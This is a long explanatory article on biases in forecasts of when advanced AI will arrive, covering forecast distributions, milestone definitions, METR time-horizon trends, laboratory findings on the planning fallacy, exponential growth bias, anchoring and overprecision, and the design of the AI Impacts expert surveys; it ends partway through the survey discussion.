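# Biases in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how forecasters correct for them

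## AI timeline forecasts and the ways they can be biased

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every job that people now do. AI researchers give these forecasts in surveys, hobbyists and professional forecasters post them on prediction sites, and a few research groups produce them with mathematical models. The forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI improves and what could slow it down, and partly because of their own biases. Psychologists have found that people expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do (the planning fallacy), which would make AI forecasts too early if that habit carries over to AI. People also underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage (exponential growth bias), which ought to make the forecasts too late. Some forecasters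 adjust their dates to correct for both biases.

### Reading a forecast

People usually quote a timeline as a single year. Behind the year there should be a forecast distribution, meaning the probabilities that a forecaster spreads over possible arrival dates. Here is an invented one. At the start of 2027 a forecaster, Mira, gives these chances for some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
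|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 9% | 13% |
| 2029 | 12% | 25% |
| 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| 2031 | 8% | 43% |
| 2032 | 7% | 50% |
| 2033 to 2065 | 40% | 90% |
| After 2065, or never | 10% | |

Mira thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives before late 2028, a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2032, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2065 or never. Those three dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of her forecast. The 50th percentile is her median date, and the period from late 2028 to 2065 is her 80% interval.

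Mira's most likely single year is 2029, yet she thinks arrival after 2029 three times as likely as arrival by then. Most timelines have this lopsided shape. Arrival cannot come before today but it can come very late, so the probability piles up near the present and then thins out over decades. The peak marks the year with the highest chance of its own. The median comes only when half of all the probability has gone by, and the long tail on the right holds a good deal of it. If Mira moved some probability from the early 2030s to the 2050s, her peak would stay at 2029 while her median moved later. (An average date is no use here. With any chance of "never", the average is infinite.)

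Newspapers have compared different statistics when reporting how a forecast changed. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, named for a year close to the most likely one in the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors. The group later released a new model, and it complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with the date the model produces when every input is set to its middle value. One newspaper also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The date from middle-value inputs can be mistaken for a median too, but the group warns that it can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

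Surveys rarely ask respondents for a full probability curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. The forecast between and beyond the three points therefore depends on the type of curve chosen. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts judged that more flexible curves barely change the result, but that taking the median across respondents instead of the mean changes it a lot.

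Charts of such surveys often have a shaded band around the average curve that shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of the forecast itself. The band narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys because the sample grew from 738 people to 2,778, even though the researchers' predictions had not converged.

### What is supposed to arrive

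A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to. The surveys by Grace and colleagues use two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so either milestone could arrive before machines have replaced any workers. Respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although the definitions look nearly equivalent.

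Even specialists misread these labels. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. They also use HLMI to mean an older and much easier target, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human.

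Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no standard definition. Sarma and colleagues call it a family of related concepts and mostly use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a far more specific question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers physical work, so a system could pass the panel's test years before HLMI arrives.

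The panel's headline date also assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. An expert who held exactly those two views would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later.

Prediction sites need terms that a referee can check. The AGI question on the site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours calls this definition "not great" in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Sarma and colleagues think checkable terms narrow the target and so probably make the dates on such sites earlier than those in surveys. The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones separately. One is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers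 than stop using AI for software engineering.

A person who forecasts the Automated Coder for 2030 and a person who forecasts HLMI for 2045 may not disagree at all, because these are different milestones. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because a capability can exist for years before firms use it widely.

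Researchers can already measure one other quantity, an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each system relating its chance of success to the time people took. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%. They found that the best systems' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

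An AI with a two-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended.

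Converting time horizons into an AGI date requires further, questionable assumptions. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated one model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and since May 2026 it has marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolation magnifies these problems. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's model can put the Automated Coder's date anywhere between 2028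 and 2050 depending on a single uncertain parameter, which sets how far the growth of time horizons will speed up.

### Four ways to be wrong

A forecaster's dates can be too early or too late, and the ranges around them can be too narrow or too wide. The same forecast can easily have both kinds of error, such as a date that is too early and a range that is too narrow.

The simplest score for a date forecast is its signed error, which is the forecast median minus the year of arrival. An error of −3 means the forecast was three years too early. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each forecast dates for five milestones that have since arrived.

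| Milestone | Ana's error (years) | Ben's error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | −3 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean signed error | −2 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Ana's errors lean one way. Their average, −2, is her bias. Ben's errors are just as large overall but lean nowhere, and statisticians call that scatter noise. The mean squared error (square each error, then average) splits exactly into the two parts:

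mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the errors

For Ana that is 4 + 3.2, and for Ben 0 + 7.2. The two parts have different remedies. Moving all of Ana's dates two years later would remove the 4. No uniform shift can help Ben, but averaging his dates with other people's might, since scattered errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares, which is why *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a statistical paper on combining forecasts, lists removing bias as a separate step.

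Noise gets less attention than bias and may deserve more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent most of his career studying bias, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that he suspected noise was the worse source of error in many situations. There is decent evidence for this in forecasting. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community and compared three ways of improving forecasts. Noise reduction accounted for most of the benefit of each method, even the training meant to remove bias.

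The width of a forecaster's ranges should be scored separately, using interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Someone who gives twenty 80% intervals should find about sixteen outcomes inside them. Eleven inside would suggest that the ranges are too narrow, a fault called overprecision, and all twenty inside would suggest that they are too wide. A forecaster with perfectly sized ranges would get eleven or fewer inside about one time in a hundred, and all twenty about as rarely. With five intervals, the same forecaster would get three or fewer inside about one time in four, so five intervals provide very little evidence about whether the ranges are the right width.

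If a forecaster's ranges miss too many outcomes, and every miss falls after the 90th percentile, the ranges may be wide enough but too early. For AI timelines, the width of a range and its position are also linked, because a forecaster who becomes less sure has little room to extend the range toward the present. Most of the extra width goes into later dates, and the median tends to move later too.

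### Where a lean comes from

Kahneman distinguished between bias as an average error and bias as a psychological mechanism that inclines a person toward a particular mistake. The planning fallacy is one such mechanism. Ana's average error of −2 could have arisen without any flaw in her thinking.

Selection can bias the published forecasts even when every forecaster reasons well. A hundred people might each think carefully about AI and reach median dates that centre on 2050. If the twenty with the earliest dates are the ones who find the subject urgent, take jobs in it and write about it, a survey of the written record will find dates well before 2050. Publication can have the same effect if editors and readers prefer striking predictions. Incentives can also bias forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with money in AI companies may want to manipulate prediction-market prices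 to influence the story about AI, and that this is easy in markets on distant questions, which have few traders.

Researchers can check for some kinds of selection bias. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers answered their survey at similar rates, which is some evidence that the replies weren't skewed toward particular groups. But response rates can't show whether people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

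Lack of information is distinct from both bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster must give the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first should say 50% if it landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. The better-informed person will score better on average, but the 25% answer involves no bias or noise. A forecaster who had seen neither toss but believed the coin lands heads 60% of the time would be biased, and would say 36%. A forecaster who changed their answer because of an unrelated coin would be adding noise. Similarly, a forecaster can miss an AI milestone without being biased if nobody outside one laboratory knew about a breakthrough.

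This is why a single missed forecast is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that Mira's milestone arrives in 2029. Her median was about three years too late, but she had put a 25% chance on arrival by then, and events with a 25% chance happen often. Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias in forecasts of one event. This is true even if a thousand people forecast the same milestone and nearly all of them predict too late a date, because the same luck in that one outcome affects all their errors.

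Kahneman thought bias could be recognised in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a candidate because she is a woman. But recognising it there depends on knowing the employer's reasons, and a forecaster's reasons can't be inferred from a wrong date alone. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive at most once, so nobody can compare forecast errors across many arrivals to see whether they lean early or late. Evidence of bias has to come from forecasts of other things, or from studying how people arrive at their answers.

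### Offsetting

Offsetting means correcting an estimate by weighing biases that push it in opposite directions against each other. In the earlier example, Mira reached a median of the end of 2032 through object-level reasoning, that is, from the evidence about AI itself. She then considers that she learned most of what she knows from people who went into AI forecasting because they expected AI soon, so she adds four years. (Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recalls using a similar rule of thumb around 2021.) She also thinks she probably underrates exponential growth, as most people do, so she subtracts three years. Her corrected median is the end of 2033. She has no measurements to support the size of either adjustment, and she may already have allowed for one of these biases when she first read the evidence.

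## Laboratory experiments on predicting dates, growth and ranges

Mira moved her date three years earlier to correct for exponential growth bias, but she guessed the size of the correction. Psychologists have measured this bias and several others, mostly by asking students questions whose answers the researchers could check immediately or within a few weeks. The biases are probably not the same size in AI forecasts, but they might run in the same direction if they have the same causes.

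### The planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group finished by their own best-estimate date. The students had also given a date for the case where "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by then.

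The predictions were still informative, since students who gave later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A forecaster with the same bias could order a list of milestones correctly but date them all too early.

The students seem to have believed their predictions. In a second experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check their predictions, and those students were as optimistic as the others. On average, the students felt 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished 37% of them by the date they had given.

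The same three psychologists later asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. The essay *Planning Fallacy* reports that 13% had finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. The students' estimates were too early and their ranges too narrow. A rough calculation can assume that both the students' beliefs and the actual finishing times followed bell curves. The 13% and 45% figures then imply that the actual curve was about 2.3 times as wide as the one the students had in mind, and that its centre lay beyond their 99% date. On the same assumption, 20% would have finished by their 75% date, close to the actual 19%. Moving every date later by the same amount would not have corrected the narrow ranges.

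To find out why people underestimate how long their work will take, Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and problems on earlier projects 1%. When asked, most could recall an earlier project that had run late. But they attributed their own lateness to more temporary and specific causes than they did a friend's, which made it easy to ignore. In another experiment, students who had just described their record with similar assignments were still too optimistic about the next one.

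Other psychologists have since found the fallacy in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to the literature review in *Backward planning*. There is little doubt that it exists, but it is much less clear that it affects AI forecasters, because it concerns people's predictions about their own work.

### Planners and observers

Buehler and colleagues also tested how people predict when someone else will finish a task. In one experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. On average, they predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. In the next experiment, each of 123 new students received a file about one of the original students and predicted when that person would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, overestimating the actual time by 1.7 days, whereas the original students had underestimated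 it by 1.3.

Nearly half of the observers mentioned the planner's record, against 2% of the planners, and observers mentioned possible problems about four times as often. The record was misleading in this case, because planners had reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline but finished this task earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues therefore don't expect observers' predictions to be too late in general. They expect them to be too early when a task takes longer than similar tasks have taken before.

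An engineer who predicts when her own company will finish its next model is a planner. A hobbyist on a prediction site is an observer. An AI researcher who answers a survey about machines doing every job is mostly an observer too, because other people will do nearly all of the work. Even the head of a leading AI company is only partly a planner when the milestone depends on chips, power stations and rival laboratories.

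Observers can pick up some of a planner's optimism. Those who saw only the planners' thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw only the planners' past completion times predicted 8.8. The difference is small and the evidence for it is weak, but it is a reason for some caution about outside forecasts that rely heavily on companies' published roadmaps.

The observers' tendency to predict late dates may not carry over to AI either. Their answers depended heavily on the deadline, averaging 5.1 days when the planner had one week and 11.7 when the planner had two, and AI has no deadline. So the planning fallacy is a good reason to distrust a company's date for its own product, but a weak reason to add years to an outsider's timeline. The observer experiment doesn't justify subtracting years from it.

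### Exponential growth bias

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. If the trend continues, the index will reach 22,026 in 1980, a number that Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find hard to believe. When Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue such series by intuition, it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

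A simple model fits these answers well. A series that really grows by a factor of e^b each year (e is about 2.718) is continued as if the yearly factor were

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth that a person takes into account and α is a correction that varies from person to person. For most people β was about 0.20 with numbers and only 0.04 with graphs. In the example b is 1. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.20 multiplies by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and arrives at 403 for 1980, less than 2% of the right answer.

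The model can also be used to calculate errors in dates. With α = 1, a person's expected wait for the series to reach some level is the true wait divided by β. At β = 0.20, a level that is five years away seems 25 years away, so the bias would make AI timelines too late.

Forecasters rarely work the way these subjects did, though, and several changes to the task shrink the error. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did much better with falling series, where the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65 and about a quarter of people extrapolated correctly. People did better still when asked when a falling series would reach a given level, rather than what level it would reach by a given year. AI forecasters also predict a date, but usually from measures that rise, a combination Timmers and Wagenaar didn't test.

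Describing growth by its doubling time also helps people predict it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked how many it would have after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. These rates are equivalent, and both lead to about a million cases.

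| Growth over 30 days | Correct answer | Median answer, given the daily rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Slow (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

When growth was fast, 90% of students answered too low when given the daily rate, and 67% did when given the doubling time. When growth was slow and they were given the doubling time, only 41% answered too low, and the median answer was slightly too high. More than four in five students thought that other participants had underestimated the fast growth.

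People who follow AI usually see the growth of time horizons described by its doubling time, which is the more helpful form. The slow case in the experiment had just under four doublings and the fast case had ten. If time horizons double every seven months, four doublings take a little over two years and ten take almost six. The experiment therefore suggests that the bias should matter little for forecasts of the next couple of years, and a good deal more for forecasts that extend the trend to the early 2030s.

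The scale of a chart's axis can also bias forecasts. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth when the vertical axis was linear and overestimated it when the axis was logarithmic, with each equal step up multiplying the value by the same amount. Charts of AI time horizons often use a logarithmic axis, so their readers may overestimate growth, the opposite of the classic bias. Giving people more data doesn't seem to improve their extrapolations of exponential growth, judging by *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

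*Misperception of Exponential Growth* separates the arithmetic part of the error, which a calculator can remove, from a conceptual part, which it can't, and reports that people strongly overestimate how accurate their answers are. Someone forecasting AI might extend a trend correctly on a spreadsheet, find the result absurd, and then move the date toward something that feels normal. The bias could return at that step, though none of these experiments tested for this.

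### Whether AI progress is exponential

Underestimating exponential growth makes the predicted date too late only if the growth continues. If progress soon levels off, a forecaster who makes this error may be right by luck.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that levelling off was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens toward a ceiling. METR had considered an S-curve but placed the inflection point far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

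They also offered an explanation for why progress had looked exponential. In their second model, a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, meaning the training that teaches models to work through a problem in steps:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. Ge and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the model, that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing fast until the last component flattens, because each new technology takes over as the previous one slows. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, progress would level off unless someone found another advance as large as reasoning.

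The statistical evidence for the S-curve was weak. The simple S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. Without logarithms, a 10% error on GPT-5 counts for more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, so the newest few models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile.

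Later measurements are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. In mid-2025 the best horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the ceiling should have been between three and four hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised tasks, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

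The two-component model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026. By then the best systems were near or above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its older tasks unreliable. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not support the predicted plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

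Growth appears to have sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 onward. These rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by only about five months at the recent pace.

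A better objection to using the trend is that it may describe the wrong kind of work. Exponential growth is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 131 days, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 22 months. Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that kind of extrapolation predicts, in which case the delay would be longer.

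The growth on checkable tasks is real, and people who expected it to fade during 2026 were wrong. A forecaster therefore has good reason to correct for exponential growth bias when extending that trend. But the correction doesn't help the forecaster estimate how far the trend must go before AI reaches a milestone such as HLMI, or whether judgement improves as fast as coding.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen or started from. In the best-known experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.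 Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when the starting point came from the problem itself. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Timmers and Wagenaar got their idea of using falling series, which also begin with the large numbers, from this work.

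Anchoring effects have replicated well. In a large replication project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated several anchoring experiments in 36 samples of people and found strong effects.

For an AI timeline, the direction of the error depends on the anchor. Someone who has just read a scenario set in 2027 will tend to give an earlier date than they otherwise would, while a survey with a median in the 2040s will tend to make their answer later. A forecaster's own last published date can also be an anchor, in which case they adjust their forecast too little in response to new evidence.

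If many forecasters anchor on the same famous date, averaging their forecasts can't remove the bias they share. Agreement among forecasters who have read each other's work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who worked independently.

### Overprecision

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high figure and was supposed to be, say, 80% sure that the answer lay between them. The answers fell inside these ranges far less often than that. Random variation in how wide people make their ranges can cause some of the shortfall, but Soll and Klayman showed that the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers,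 so the overconfidence comes partly from how people produce a range and not only from a general excess of confidence.

*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated overprecision from overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others, which earlier researchers had often confused with it. On hard quizzes people overrated their scores but thought they had done worse than others, while on easy quizzes they did the reverse. Overprecision was more consistent than either. A forecaster who is modest about their abilities and thinks others know more can still give ranges that are far too narrow.

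Tversky and Kahneman attributed narrow ranges to anchoring, in which a person starts from a best guess, moves outward to find a low and a high figure, and stops too soon in each direction. Others think people consider too few ways they could be wrong. The two explanations are compatible, and both apply readily to a forecaster who favours one account of how AI will develop.

Experience seems to reduce overconfidence a little. In an experiment with 20 rounds of guessing, *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* reports that people were 55.5% confident on average and right 50.3% of the time. Their confidence fell from 60.2% in the first round to 52.8% in the last, but people forecasting the arrival of HLMI won't get 20 rounds to learn from.

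Overprecision doesn't by itself make a forecast too early or too late, but in a lopsided forecast like Mira's, a range that is too narrow will often come with a median that is too early. General-knowledge quizzes can't establish whether AI forecasters' ranges are too narrow.

### Detailed scenarios and lists of obstacles

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but people often judge that it does, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it on people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average,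 although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to imagine.

The forecast "AGI arrives by 2030" is at least as probable as "by 2030 a company automates its programming, uses the savings to speed up its research, and builds AGI". A reader may still find the longer forecast more convincing because of its detail, so detailed scenarios could make timelines too early. A scenario that describes a route the reader had never considered should make the reader think AGI by 2030 more likely than before, but added detail alone should not.

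Tversky and Koehler (1994) developed a more general account, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into its parts, or unpacking it, tends to make it seem more likely because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

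Unpacking can move an AI timeline earlier or later. Mira thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2032, so suppose that "by 2032" and "later or never" each have a support of 6. She then reads a list of obstacles, such as a war over Taiwan, a shortage of electricity and a ban on large training runs, and the support for "later or never" rises to 9. Her probability of arrival by 2032 falls to 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, and her median moves later. If she had instead read a list of possible routes to AI, the support for "by 2032" might have risen to 9 and her probability to 60%. Either shift could happen even if she already knew about every item on the list.

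This effect is less reliable than anchoring. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into unusual examples could make people judge it less likely, apparently because they thought about the examples and neglected the rest of the category. A list of far-fetched obstacles might therefore make delay seem less likely.

Forecasters can also go wrong when they multiply the probabilities of a list of requirements. If someone names six things that must happen before AGI arrives and gives each an 80% chance, the product is 26%. That is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Success at one step often makes the next more likely, and a forecaster who overlooks this will get too low a probability and too late a date.

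### From students to AI forecasters

The table gives the direction in which each bias would push an AI timeline if it carried over from the laboratory.

| Bias | Direction for an AI timeline | Strength of the laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Too early, when people forecast their own work | Strong |
| Observers' reliance on the past | Too late if AI outpaces its past, too early if it falls behind | Weak: one experiment, with deadlines |
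| Exponential growth bias | Too late, if the growth continues | Strong for quick guesses, weaker with doubling times |
| Anchoring | Toward whichever date came first | Strong |
| Overprecision | Range too narrow, often with a median that is too early | Strong |
| Conjunction fallacy | Too early after a detailed scenario of success | Strong, but with few tests on real forecasts |
| Unpacking | Earlier after a list of routes, later after a list of obstacles | Mixed |

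The tasks in these experiments are probably a more serious limitation than the use of students, since professionals make similar errors. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study of engineers who consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power-station equipment, and the conjunction fallacy also appeared among professional analysts. In the experiments, Timmers and Wagenaar gave people 30 seconds for each series, and Schonger and Sele told participants not to use a calculator. Someone forecasting AI may spend months on a model and discuss it with critics, which could remove some errors and introduce others.

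Forecasters of HLMI also have no obvious set of earlier cases to compare with. A student who ignores the record of their last ten essays makes an identifiable mistake, because the next essay will be much like the others. A forecaster of HLMI has to choose between the records of earlier AI milestones, of general-purpose inventions such as electricity, and of the last five years of time horizons. These give very different dates, and the experiments don't show which to use.

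Psychologists mostly studied these biases one at a time, but a forecaster may have several at once. Someone who works at an AI company, has just read a vivid scenario and distrusts steep curves has reasons to err both early and late. None of these experiments measured the net error of such a person, and their results can't simply be added because they are in different units (days on a thesis, percentages of a disease count, and points on a wheel).

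## How question wording moves the dates AI researchers give

The largest surveys of AI researchers include experiments on wording. The organisers phrase a question in two ways, randomly assign each respondent one version, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the wording. Unlike the laboratory subjects, these respondents know AI and are forecasting AI milestones. The experiments can show that answers depend on how the question is worded, but not which answer is right.

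### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The survey drew 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The most detailed analyses use the 2023 round.

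According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers of the 2023 survey wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues, which was everyone whose contact details they could find. Earlier rounds used two venues. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. The organisers paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part.

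The sample may make the survey's forecasts slightly too late. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that this group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents. Few respondents were practised forecasters, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

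The organisers put most questions to a random part of the sample so that they could include more questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. The organisers also randomly assigned each person to give either years or probabilities.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

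Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone would reach each one. Grace and colleagues call this the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half saw the fixed-years framing, which listed three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same forecast distribution either way.

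Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts in 2024, lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

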